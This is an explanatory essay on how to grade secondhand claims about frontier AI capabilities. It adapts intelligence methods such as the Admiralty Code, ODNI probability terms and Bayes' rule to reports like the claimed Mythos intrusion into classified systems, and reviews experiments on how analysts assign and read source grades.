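# Grading the credibility of secondhand claims about frontier AI capabilities

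## Why claims about AI capabilities reach most people secondhand

In June 2026, US senator Mark Warner told a Senate committee that, according to the general who heads the National Security Agency (NSA), an AI model had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. To judge that claim, a reader would need to know what test the agency ran, how much of it the general saw, what he told the senator, what "broke into" meant in that test, and how much human help the model had, but little of this is public. The model was Anthropic's Mythos, and both Anthropic and the NSA declined to comment for the Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*.

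Much of what the public hears about the strongest AI systems is secondhand. Somebody watches a test and tells somebody else, and the account passes through an official, a spokesperson or a newspaper before anyone outside hears it. Intelligence services have the same problem with their agents' reports, and they long ago developed ways to grade a source separately from the information it supplies. Grading a secondhand claim about AI similarly means estimating how probable it is from who saw the evidence, what the speaker stands to gain, exactly what is being claimed, whether other reports are independent, and how often such claims have held up before.

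### Models, capabilities and secondhand claims

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The term has no agreed threshold. The closest thing to an official US threshold comes from President Trump's executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order leaves it to the director of the NSA to decide which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified process for measuring their skill at cyber operations.

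A capability is something an AI system can do under particular conditions, such as a given set of tools, number of attempts and amount of human help. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers by Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues, published by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, distinguishes a criterion, which a test can measure directly, from a construct, which is abstract and can't be measured directly. Accuracy at arithmetic is a criterion and intelligence is a construct. High accuracy at arithmetic is good evidence that a model would work as a calculator, but very weak evidence that it is intelligent. Claims in the news tend to fall between the two. For example, "It can break encryption" sounds like a measured result, but its meaning depends on the type of encryption, the computing power and the time allowed.

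A claim about what an AI system can do is firsthand if it comes to the reader directly from someone who observed the evidence, for example by running the test or reading the logs. It is secondhand if the person making it did not observe the evidence, or if it reached the reader through someone who did not. Warner's statement is secondhand for both reasons, since he was repeating the general and most people encountered his words in the press. A company's statement about its own model is harder to classify. Its engineers presumably saw the results, but the people who drafted the statement may not have, and the reader can rarely tell.

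A firsthand claim can also be unverified. When an engineer describes her own test, a reader who cannot repeat it still has to decide whether to believe her. Access to the evidence itself would let the reader check the claim. Anyone with an account can try a released model on the task in question, but outsiders cannot do this with the most talked-about systems.

### Why outsiders depend on reports

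The most capable systems are often internal models, which a company uses or tests but has not released to the public. In August 2026, the news outlet Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* drew on Anthropic's own risk report to describe one that appears to be more powerful than Mythos and that Anthropic did not plan to release. Mythos itself went only to vetted partners, and even specialists can lose that kind of access suddenly. Britain's AI Security Institute, a leading tester of advanced AI, could no longer use Mythos when the Trump administration put export controls on it in June, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI*.

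A December 2026 disclosure about encryption shows how little information outsiders may have for judging a capability claim. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had consulted the US government about what to disclose and when, restricted access to the findings, and declined to publish their methods or the exact timeline of discovery. Neither they nor the government named the affected standards, and nobody would say whether the flaws weaken the mathematical assumptions behind those standards or break them completely, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) noted.

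There is good reason for this secrecy, since a published method would also help attackers, but it left everyone else to guess from indirect signs. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that seemingly mixed messages from government and industry had left even cybersecurity experts struggling to tell how severe the threat was. Bitcoin fell sharply that week and shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply, as investors acted on claims that hardly any of them could check.

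Governments also test AI models, so companies are not the only source of claims about them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that evaluates AI models, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of leading models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give the office versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. An official who describes such a test may therefore be describing a system that the public will never use, even after the company releases a model under the same name.

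Some of this work happens in classified settings, and the executive order added a classified benchmarking process. The order has agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but does not require them to tell the public. In August the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the voluntary testing program, as DiMolfetta reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and judges which models meet it, with no qualified outside party to catch errors. Liu proposes bringing in federally funded research centers as assessors. Because these centers have cleared staff, they would give officials a second opinion, but members of the public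 would probably still hear about the results secondhand.

Companies also choose which results to publish. Lawrence Chan, a researcher who works on model evaluations, collected examples in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* in July 2024. The techniques he described are still current, though the models are long out of date. Chan found that OpenAI advertised a score of 88.7% for GPT-4o on a broad test of academic knowledge, after prompting it to reason step by step and comparing it with models that had received no such prompt. GPT-4o scored 87.2% when tested the same way as the others. The announcement also covered only six of the ten standard tests that Anthropic had included when it launched a competing model a few months earlier.

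Selection can also make a model look weaker. OpenAI once tested whether GPT-4 helped people with the steps of designing a biological weapon, and split the job into five parts. According to Chan, the combined improvement across the parts was statistically significant. OpenAI instead treated the parts as five unrelated tests, which called for a much stricter threshold on each, and reported no significant effect. Neither case involved a false number. Chan thinks specific claims about test scores are almost always correct but headline claims are often misleading, and he suggests looking up which tests and comparisons a company used. That works fairly well for released models, because outsiders can run the tests the company left out, but they can't do this for internal models.

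### Who does the talking

Companies describe tests they ran on their own systems, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the cryptographic weaknesses. Officials describe tests the government ran, or pass on what companies told them in private; an unnamed US official assured Caputo and colleagues that "the world is not ending". Legislators such as Warner mostly repeat what officials have told them. Employees talk about models their employers have not released, and Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report such concerns in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Rivals make claims about one another's systems. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) covers Anthropic's accusation that Chinese companies trained their cheaper models on the outputs of its model Claude. Reporters carry these accounts to the public and sometimes make claims of their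 own, as VandeHei (2026) did in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* when he wrote that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models".

### Three questions that people run together

When a newspaper quotes an official on what a model can do, a reader can ask whether the official said it, whether the official was in a position to know, and whether it is true. People who argue about AI news constantly shift between these questions, though the answer to one is often a poor guide to the others.

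The easiest part of a secondhand claim to check is usually whether the person said it, which a fact-checker can confirm from a recording or transcript. *The Economist* quoted Warner accurately, but Shashank Joshi, who wrote the article, later said it would be a mistake to take the line literally, according to Straight Arrow. The accurate quotation brought an unqualified statement to a large audience without making it any more likely to be right.

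Being in a position to know requires access and competence. If the head of an agency knows about a test only from a briefing, the access that counts is that of the people who wrote the briefing. An engineer who ran the test has access but might misjudge what the result means for, say, bank security.

A well-placed source doesn't guarantee that a claim is true, because well-placed people misremember, simplify and sometimes lie, and a lack of firsthand knowledge doesn't rule out a correct guess.

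Nobody doubts that VandeHei wrote the sentence about rejected models, but he gives no source for it, so readers can't tell from the article whether the information came from someone in a position to know. The claim is somewhat surprising, because the White House stated in the June order that nothing in the section on testing authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. It could still be true, since officials can pressure a company without having the legal power to stop it, and VandeHei writes that they keep the arrangement secret. Moderate confidence in the claim is reasonable.

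Treating a badly sourced claim as refuted is a mistake, and people notice it less readily than the mistake of believing a claim because it was quoted accurately. If a report comes from someone with no access and no special knowledge, the claim is about as probable as it was before the report appeared.

### Probability as a degree of belief

Probability here means a degree of belief, a figure between 0% and 100% for how confident a person is that a claim is true. An internal model either can or cannot do the task in question, so the probability reflects what the reader knows rather than chance.

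The prior is the probability a reader gives a claim before considering a particular report of it. It is based on everything else the reader knows, such as what released models can already do. The likelihood ratio measures the report's strength as evidence. It is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Bayes' rule, which bears the name of the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, combines the two. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

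new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

With *C* for the claim and *R* for the report, and with a vertical bar for "given", the same rule reads:

P(*C* | *R*) / P(not *C* | *R*) = [P(*C*) / P(not *C*)] × [P(*R* | *C*) / P(*R* | not *C*)]

The probability that the claim is true given the report is P(*C*) × P(*R* | *C*) / P(*R*), and the probability that it is false given the report is P(not *C*) × P(*R* | not *C*) / P(*R*). Dividing the first by the second cancels P(*R*), so a reader can compare the two cases without working out how probable the report was overall.

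Suppose a reader starts with a 20% prior that some unreleased model can do a certain task, which is odds of 1 to 4. An official then announces that the model can do it, and the reader judges that the official would be four times as likely to say this if it were true as if it were false. Multiplying the odds by 4 gives 1 to 1, or a probability of 50%.

Suppose that 20 of 100 such claims are true, and that officials announce 80% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones, which is a likelihood ratio of 4. They will then make 16 true announcements and 16 false ones. Half of the announcements are wrong, even though officials announce 80% of the true claims, because there were four times as many false claims as true ones to begin with.

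A likelihood ratio above 1 raises the probability of the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. Reports with a ratio near 1 are common. If a speaker has never seen the evidence, or a paraphrase has changed what she said, the report would have been almost as likely had the claim been false. Likewise, if the NSA would decline to comment on a classified test whatever the outcome, its refusal to comment on Mythos should not change anyone's estimate.

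## How intelligence services grade sources and reports

The best-known system for grading secondhand information is the Admiralty Code, which pairs a letter for the source with a number for the information. Britain's Naval Intelligence Division, part of the Admiralty, developed it in the Second World War. A blog post by Pangea Research, *The Admiralty Code*, dates it to 1939. Hanson writes in an article also called *The Admiralty Code* (2015) that police departments, intelligence agencies and the US Army now use it too, and recommends it to students for judging information on the internet.

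NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence, Counter-Intelligence and Security* (AJP-2, 2016) includes both scales, as does AJP-2.1, the more detailed doctrine on procedures under it. NATO's analysts grade reports after sorting them and before interpreting them together.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: no doubts about honesty or competence, and a perfect record | 1 | Confirmed by other sources: agrees with information that came from somewhere else |
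| B | Usually reliable: minor doubts, and a mostly good record | 2 | Probably true: earlier reports make it likely, but they may not have a separate origin |
| C | Fairly reliable: some doubts, but some valid information in the past | 3 | Possibly true: little support, but no conflict with what is known |
| D | Not usually reliable: serious doubts, despite some valid information in the past | 4 | Doubtful: tends to conflict with what is known |
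| E | Unreliable: not trustworthy or competent, and a record of false information | 5 | Improbable: contradicts earlier information or conflicts sharply with what is known |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged: too little is known about the source | 6 | Truth cannot be judged: there is nothing to compare it with |

The labels are NATO's. The explanations of the letters paraphrase a US Army field manual, as reproduced in the Wikipedia article *Intelligence source and information reliability*. The explanations of the numbers paraphrase a 2003 NATO standard.

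### Rating a report step by step

Hanson's main example is the loss of the Australian cruiser HMAS *Sydney*, which disappeared off Western Australia with her whole crew in November 1941. The only witnesses were sailors from the *Kormoran*, a German raider disguised as a Dutch merchant ship. They told interrogators that *Sydney* came within about 1,000 yards to identify their ship, that they opened fire with torpedoes and guns, and that they last saw her burning on the horizon.

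An evaluator starts with the source's reputation, motive and competence. Hanson finds the sailors' reputation hard to judge because of wartime prejudice. Their motives were a bigger problem, because they wanted to look brave and loyal, and once interrogators had threatened some of them with war crimes charges, they had a reason to lie to save their lives. Their competence varied, and the interrogators carefully separated the men who had seen the battle from those repeating what crewmates had told them in the life rafts. Hanson thinks an evaluator might have given them a D or an E, mainly because of their motives.

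The evaluator then sets the letter aside and compares the information with everything else known about the subject, which usually means splitting the report into separate claims. Much of the German account fitted normal naval practice, but no other source could verify it, so Hanson rates those details no higher than 3. Hanson would rate two other claims very low, which on this scale means a 4 or a 5. One is that *Sydney* came close to the German ship, although Australian procedure was to inspect a suspicious ship from a safe distance. The other is that *Sydney* sank without survivors although its ammunition had not exploded, which had happened to hardly any modern warship.

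Finally, the evaluator records the pairs, perhaps D3 for the ordinary details and D5 for the close approach, and revises them if new information arrives. In this case the new information took more than sixty years to arrive. Many Australians believed the Germans had lied to hide a war crime, and several expeditions looked for the wrecks far from the position the German captain had given. In 2008 searchers found both ships close to that position.

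Hanson thinks the public's disbelief was probably reasonable, given what people knew. The choice of where to search is harder to defend. The captain's D grade was a reason to give little weight to the position he reported, but it was hardly evidence that the wrecks were somewhere else.

### Why F and 6 are not bad grades

The scales run from A to E and from 1 to 5. F and 6 mean that the evaluator can't judge, though they are easily mistaken for the lowest grades. The US Army describes an F source as one that "may or may not be reliable", and Hanson recommends treating an F6 report as not yet on the scale.

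A source with a record of false reports gets an E, while an agent who has never reported before gets an F, however honest she may be. A report gets a 5 when it conflicts with good information and a 6 when there is no information to compare it with, as with the first report about a secret base.

In the short run, E and F grades may have much the same effect on a reader's estimate. A known fabricator would make the claim whether or not it was true, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. For an unknown source, the ratio could be close to 1 or far above it. The reader cannot yet tell which, so an F source, unlike an E source, is worth finding out more about.

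### Why the two ratings are separate

Under NATO's doctrine, evaluators rate the source and the report independently, because a normally impeccable source is sometimes wrong and a true report does not prove that its source is reliable.

Suppose an agent with a spotless ten-year record reports that a submarine left port on Monday, but photographs from Tuesday show it at the dock. This report is an A5. An evaluator impressed by the agent's record might raise it to A3, which would hide the contradiction from the next reader. Another might lower the agent's grade to C for a single mistake. A grade of A5 shows the next reader a conflict to explain. Perhaps the agent confused two submarines, or the enemy put a dummy at the dock.

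An E1 grade is just as awkward. Suppose a known fabricator sells the news that a minister has resigned, and two embassies have already heard it from their own contacts. The news is true, but that doesn't make the fabricator more trustworthy, since he may have heard it from one of those contacts. A fabricator also has reason to mix in some true reports, because they help him sell the false ones.

The instruction to ignore the source when choosing the number makes sense only if the number measures how well the information fits with everything except the source's own word. If it stood for the overall probability that the report is true, the evaluator would have to consider the source, because a report from a good source is more likely to be true. A reader who combines the letter and number counts the source once, or twice if the evaluator has already given a better number because the source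 is good. This separation is hard to maintain, and in experiments evaluators have mostly given matching pairs such as B2 and C3.

The user still has to decide what to do with each pair of grades. Hanson would accept A1 and B2, reject D4 and E5, and treat C3 as borderline. For a B5, he suggests keeping an open mind until more information arrives, and for an E2, looking closely at why the source is offering the information. He leaves the exact cutoffs to the user, but warns that someone who marks almost everything as uncertain will avoid mistakes but probably never reach a decision.

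### Describing sources and stating confidence

A letter grade does not show why the evaluator chose it. A C could mean an honest witness with a poor view, or an expert with a strong motive to exaggerate. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees US intelligence agencies, addresses this problem in Intelligence Community Directive 206.

ODNI's directive *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* provides for a "source descriptor", "a brief, narrative exposition of factors" that bear on the quality or credibility of a single source. These factors include the source's access, motivation, expertise and possible bias, the age of the information, and the possibility of deception. ODNI also strongly encourages a summary statement on the strengths and weaknesses of all the sources together, which ones matter most to the main judgments, and where they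 support or contradict one another. Analysts should cite "the most original source" that has the information in a usable form. For AI news, that would usually be a company's own technical report rather than an article about it.

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, planned a similar change in 2005, after an official inquiry criticized the intelligence on Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. It would add descriptions of each source's access, identity and reliability to its reports, starting with those on Iran, according to an internal NSA newsletter item published by The Intercept as *Coming Soon to GCHQ Reports* (2018).

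The public rarely sees these descriptions. Under Directive 206, agencies remove sourcing information from any analysis they intend to publish. If an agency releases a judgment about an AI model, outsiders will probably get the conclusion without the details officials used to weigh it.

Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), covers how analysts express their own conclusions. It gives fixed meanings to words for probability:

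| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Analysts may also state their confidence in a judgment, based on the logic and evidence behind it, including the quantity and quality of their source material. But they "must not combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood" in the same sentence.

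For example, two people might each think there is a 50% chance that an unreleased model can do a certain task. One has read detailed reports from two teams that tested the model and disagreed, while the other has heard nothing about it. The first person's estimate is based on much more evidence, so one more report should usually change the second person's estimate more.

A 2024 research paper from the US government's National Intelligence University traces the rule to senior officials' complaints that they couldn't understand statements that mixed probability and confidence. In 2013, a deputy director of national intelligence issued guidance on keeping them apart. The paper also gives an example of the rule's limits. An analyst can plausibly write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow and then express moderate confidence in that judgment. But it makes no sense to write that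 Sylvania will almost certainly invade and then express low confidence, because weak evidence can't justify a probability above 95%.

Agencies still disagreed about what the confidence levels meant after the rule, and most analyses seemed to default to "moderate". For someone reading AI news, the labels probably matter less than writing down a probability and, separately, what it is based on.

### Adapting the grades to AI

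The Admiralty Code needs some changes to work well for claims about AI. The first is to grade a source's reliability separately for each subject. A general who has been right for years about military operations may deserve a B on that subject, but an F on how software performed in a test if he has no record of judging software. Given what Chan found about companies' press releases, a company might likewise get a B for a test score and a D for the slogan above it.

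A source's reliability also depends on their access to the test. NATO has analysts consider access in both ratings. In its example, a technician's details of a weapon carry more weight than those of a casual observer outside the factory. An AI company's chief executive may be more like the casual observer, depending on who briefed him. If he is repeating what an engineer told him, the engineer needs a grade too. It helps to write a short description next to the letter, such as "B: ran the test, sells the model".

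"Confirmed" also needs a stricter meaning. A claim about an AI system should get a 1 only if someone with separate access to the system has confirmed it. An outside laboratory that ran its own test counts if it tested the same system. If government testers get help with a cyberattack from a version with weaker safeguards, that doesn't confirm that the public version would help. Five newspapers quoting the same official don't count, and neither does an investor who has seen the company's slides.

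The confirmation must also cover the claim in question. When Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses they announced in December, each company had access to its own unreleased model. If they found the same weakness, each has helped confirm that it exists, but neither has confirmed how much of the work the other's model did.

Finally, evaluators should hesitate to give a 5. The code suits targets with established habits, such as a navy that always inspects ships from a distance, where a report that breaks the pattern is suspect. AI models have no such pattern, because their abilities can change a lot within months. A report that a new model can do something no earlier model could may be surprising, but it doesn't contradict the tests of the earlier models. A 5 is appropriate if the same model has failed a test of the claimed ability under similar conditions, or if the claim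 conflicts with something well established outside AI.

### Three invented reports

Suppose a company releases a model and reports that it scored 71% on a public set of programming problems. The company ran the test itself. It knows how to do so, and outsiders have confirmed its past scores, but it also sells the model, so it gets a B for reliability rather than an A. The score is consistent with the 64% that outsiders measured for the company's previous model, but nobody else has tested the new one, so the score gets a 2 for credibility. If a university group runs the same problems and gets 70%, the report becomes a B1. That grade covers only the score. If the company also calls the model "as good as a senior engineer", that claim would need a separate, worse grade.

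In another case, a newspaper quotes an unnamed employee who says that the company's internal model finished a two-week research project without help. The newspaper's good reputation makes it likely that an employee said this, but readers would grade the source F because they don't know whether the employee worked on the project, only heard about it, or has a grievance. The reporter, who knows the employee's name and job, might reasonably give a C. If released models can already finish projects of several days with some help, the claim goes beyond what anyone outside the company has seen but doesn't conflict with it, so it gets a 3. F3 is a common grade for this kind of story, and reporters could often improve it by briefly explaining how the employee knows.

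The last report is an anonymous post from an account created the day before. It says an unreleased model has found a fast way to factor the very large numbers behind a common form of encryption. The account has no record, so it gets an F. It would get an E if it had already posted several false rumors. A reader who knows nothing about cryptography cannot judge the claim and should give it a 6. A cryptographer who knows how many people have failed to find such a method might choose a 4, or perhaps a 3 after the December announcement.

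This claim is unusual because the author could prove part of it immediately. If the post included the factors of a published challenge number that nobody had factored before, any reader could multiply them and check the result. The claim that somebody had factored the number would then be graded F1, but readers would still have only an anonymous account's word that an AI model had done it.

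## How well the grades work in experiments

An evaluator grades a report with a letter and a number, and the recipient uses that grade to decide how much to believe the report. Researchers have tested both steps since the 1960s and found that people have trouble with each.

### Giving the grades

Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) looked at the grades on reports from a US Army field exercise. Fewer than half of the reports had grades. Samet (1975) reports in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* that 87% of the graded reports had a matching letter and number (A1, B2, C3 and so on), and 74% were graded B2. Because B2 was so common, an officer would have learned very little from seeing it.

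Evaluators who assign matching pairs aren't necessarily careless. Reports from good sources are true more often than reports from bad ones, and Samet points out that if an evaluator knows nothing else, the source's record is the best estimate of whether the report is true. But an evaluator who trusts the source and has nothing to compare the report with should write B6, because B2 would falsely imply that other information supports the report.

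Daniel Irwin and David Mandel, who study intelligence analysis, suggested in 2019 that another reason evaluators give B2 is that it is safe. It presents the information as worth having without making the evaluator sound overconfident or uncritical.

In a follow-up by Baker and Mace, officers on an intelligence course graded reports for which the school had its own answers. Their numbers differed from the school's about half the time, and their letters much less often. A flow diagram that broke the decision into simple questions didn't improve the grades.

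### Reading the grades

Samet's own experiment was about the second step. He studied 37 army captains who had nearly finished a course for intelligence officers, and had them do the main tasks twice, two weeks apart. He left out another 12 because some of their answers were incoherent, so the results may slightly overstate how well the code worked. Even the 21 captains who had used the grades before, typically for about a year, scored only 71% when they had to fill in missing words in the official labels.

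In the central task, a captain imagined receiving a report that his camp would be attacked the next day, and gave the probability of an attack for each combination of letter and number. Samet left out F and 6. The averages were:

| Number | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 92% | 87% | 81% | 75% |
| 2 | 86% | 81% | 74% | 64% | 56% |
| 3 | 74% | 67% | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| 4 | 55% | 48% | 42% | 32% | 24% |
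| 5 | 38% | 31% | 25% | 19% | 14% |

The number mattered about twice as much as the letter. Each step to a worse number lowered the captains' probability of an attack by about 15 percentage points on average, and each step to a worse letter lowered it by about 7. They believed a confirmed report from an unreliable source (E1, 75%) far more than an improbable report from a completely reliable one (A5, 38%). The letter still had a considerable effect. Going from E to A multiplied the odds of an attack by 4 to 8, depending on the number, while going from 5 to 1 multiplied them by 18 to 39.

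Samet got a similar result when he had the captains choose between two reports, one with the better letter and the other with the better number. For example, an A3 report might predict an attack on camp X and a C1 report an attack on camp Y. The captains chose the report with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second. When he asked which rating they would rather have, 35 of the 37 captains chose the number.

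Answers varied widely around these averages. For a typical grade, the highest and lowest answers were 45 points apart. Everyone put A1 between 88% and 100%, but the answers for E1 ran from 35% to 100%. When Samet showed the captains a rating on its own, their answers ranged from 40% to 80% for both "fairly reliable" and "possibly true".

The captains agreed much more closely on the order of the grades. Samet correlated each captain's ranking with every other captain's, and the average correlation was 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. So they could generally tell which of two grades was better, but someone who received a C3 could not tell how probable the sender thought the report was.

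Some of the disagreement may come from the task, because Samet did not tell the captains how common attacks were, so each had to supply his own prior. A captain who imagined a quiet sector and one who imagined a major offensive could interpret a grade the same way and still give different probabilities. Real users of the code have the same problem, because a grade does not include the evaluator's prior.

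Samet also checked whether the captains thought of the two ratings as independent, as the army manual required. He gave them one rating and asked how likely each value of the other was. Only 10 of the 37 answered as if the two were unrelated. The other 27 expected the ratings to match, so when given a C, they judged a 3 most likely. Twenty-four said they could not truly make the two judgments independently.

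More than 80% of the captains thought that any problems with the code were mainly the fault of officers who couldn't use it properly. Samet mostly blamed the scales. The captains' own answers support him, since they disagreed by 40 points about what "fairly reliable" meant even though they had just studied the definitions.

### Reading the same grade twice

A grade also communicates a judgment poorly if the same person reads it differently on different occasions. Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*, asked a small group of intelligence analysts twice how likely information with a particular grade was to be accurate. Their answers were more stable when the letter and number matched, as in A1 and E5, than when they conflicted sharply, as in A5 and E1. A plausible reason is that an analyst who sees A5 has to resolve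 the conflict, and may resolve it differently the next time.

But Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information*, found that analysts were least consistent on matching grades and most consistent on partly mismatched ones such as A3 and C1. They tested 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 people with no special expertise, asking about accuracy, informativeness and likelihood of use. The non-experts were also most consistent on partly mismatched grades, although for them the difference from matching grades could have been due to chance.

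The scoring rule seems to explain most of the conflict. The score in the 2023 study tends to be lower when both answers are near 0 or both are near 100, which is where people put A1 and E5. Two answers that average 95 can't be more than 10 points apart, while two that average 50 can be 100 points apart. The matching grades may have looked stable largely because their answers couldn't differ by much.

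Kelly and colleagues therefore used a new score. It divides the gap between the two answers, *p*₁ and *p*₂, by whichever is smaller, the higher answer or the distance from the lower answer to 100:

error = |*p*₁ − *p*₂| / min[max(*p*₁, *p*₂), 100 − min(*p*₁, *p*₂)]

Identical answers have an error of 0. If someone answers 50 and then 55, the error is 5/50, or 0.1. If the answers are 90 and 95, it is 5/10, or 0.5. The new rule therefore has the opposite bias, giving higher errors for answers near the ends of the scale. When Kelly and colleagues applied it to the 2023 data, the matching grades went from best to worst. Their average error was 0.30, compared with 0.23 for the badly mismatched grades and 0.20 for the partly mismatched ones.

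It is fairer to compare grades that people place near the middle of the scale, where neither rule gives one grade much advantage. Kelly and colleagues compared a matching grade, C3, with two mismatched ones, A5 and E1. The errors were 0.16 for C3, 0.21 for A5 and 0.24 for E1, and only the difference between C3 and E1 was statistically significant. This weakly supports the original idea, and Kelly and colleagues consider the question unresolved. It does seem clear that people's readings of all kinds of grades drift. Near the middle of the scale, an error of 0.2 means the same person's two answers were about 11 points apart.

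The newer experiments don't show the strong preference for the number that Samet found. In the 2023 study, analysts gave the letter and the number about equal weight when they judged accuracy. In Kelly and colleagues' study, analysts rated E1 as only slightly more likely to be accurate than A5, and A3 about the same as C1. When they judged how trustworthy the information was, they favored the report with the better letter in every comparison.

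Kelly and colleagues suggest that Samet's captains may have answered differently because they had a plausible report to consider, an attack on a camp, while the analysts saw only grades. The labels may also have mattered. Samet's captains read that a 1 meant "confirmed by other sources", which describes evidence, while the newer label, "completely credible", expresses only an evaluator's strong opinion. A reader has good reason to let confirmation outweigh a source's bad record, but less reason to let an evaluator's opinion outweigh it.

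### One rater or several

If individuals are this inconsistent, averaging several people's ratings should help. The best evidence comes from a related task, rating the quality of whole intelligence assessments. ODNI has a scale for this, based on the standards in Directive 203. *The ODNI rating scale issues abound* (van Gelder, 2019) describes the official guidance. Two raters discuss a product and agree on an evaluation, a third checks it, and they explain their ratings in written comments.

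In an experiment at the University of Melbourne, 15 people applied a slightly adapted version of the scale to 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. All had completed or were doing research degrees in the arts or humanities and had experience marking essays. They trained together for two hours, until they seemed to share an understanding of the criteria, and then spent four days rating the reports without discussing them.

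The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if raters agree perfectly and close to 0 if their ratings are unrelated. By the usual convention, values below 0.40 are poor and values above 0.75 are excellent.

| Raters averaged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

The figure for three raters describes how well the average of three people's scores would match the average from another three. It rises with the size of the group because one person's severity tends to cancel out another's generosity. By a standard approximation, if single raters have agreement *r*, the average of *k* raters has agreement of about *kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]. With *r* at 0.37, five raters would reach about 0.75. Most of the benefit comes from the first few raters, and the researchers recommended at least three.

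The raters agreed very poorly on whether a report used visual information effectively. Dropping that criterion raised agreement among three raters from 0.61 to 0.76, nearly the level six raters reached with it included.

These raters were not intelligence analysts, and they judged the quality of reasoning in a report rather than whether a source's claim was true. Their agreement also doesn't show that their grades were accurate, because raters who all overrate confident writing would agree closely on the wrong grades. Still, they had more training and clearer instructions than most people who argue about AI news, so one person's grade for a news story is probably no more dependable than a grade from one of these raters.

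### Replacing the grades with a probability

Irwin and Mandel argued in 2019 that the code makes subjective judgments look more objective than they are and gives evaluators little guidance in making them. It does not specify how often a source must have been right to earn a B ("usually reliable"), so evaluators use their own thresholds. Irwin and Mandel favor having evaluators state the probability that the information is accurate.

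Samet had proposed much the same thing in 1975. He wanted a single rating for how likely a report was to be true, based on everything the evaluator knew, including the source's record and any reports that supported or contradicted it. A 70% probability of attack leaves much less room for interpretation than "probably true", and it means the same in every language, which is useful in an alliance like NATO. Percentages can also be checked, since about 70 of every hundred reports rated at 70% should turn out to be true, while no such test exists for "fairly reliable".

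Later experiments give this proposal some support. In Kelly and colleagues' study, analysts' willingness to use a piece of information depended mainly on how accurate they thought it was, so a probability of accuracy would give them the information they most want. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that words for probability convey an implicit recommendation better than they convey the probability itself, while numbers convey the probability better. If an official says it is "likely" that an AI model can do something dangerous, listeners may learn more about what the official wants done than about how likely it is.

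Using numbers doesn't automatically make people good judges, however. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analyzed more than 60,000 assessments of uncertainty by about 2,000 national security officials from NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident, and especially prone to false positives, which means they put too much confidence in claims that were false. Letter grades wouldn't have reduced their overconfidence, and would have made it harder to detect. Friedman thinks the problem looks fixable.

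A better objection to replacing the grades with one number is that it discards information the next reader needs. In Samet's table, A5, E3 and C4 all come out at around 40%, but the reader would need to explain an A5 and find a better source for an E3.

The OSINTion's *Source Reliability Is Not a Property of the Source*, written for investigators who use public information, similarly argues for making two separate judgments. Analysts who make only a combined judgment may not notice that a reliable source lacks access, or that a well-placed source has a motive to deceive.

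Separate judgments also let evaluators revise an estimate. Suppose an evaluator gives a report a 60% chance of being true, and a month later the source turns out to have invented several other reports. If the file records only the 60%, nobody knows how much of that figure depended on the source.

A bare probability also leaves out the prior. If an evaluator gives a claim 60% after reading a report, and she started at 20%, the report moved the odds from 1 to 4 up to 3 to 2, a likelihood ratio of 6. If she started at 55%, the report hardly changed her mind. A second reader who mistakes her 60% for the strength of the report and applies it to his own prior will count some of the background evidence twice.

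Another possibility is to keep both judgments but describe them better. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) proposes sorting messages into descriptive categories. Kelly and colleagues also mention a grid by Icard that combines three kinds of source (honest, imprecise or dishonest) with three kinds of content (true, indeterminate or false). Its nine categories are easier to interpret than a code like A5. For instance, an honest source with false content has made a mistake. But Kelly and colleagues say the grid still needs testing against the Admiralty Code.

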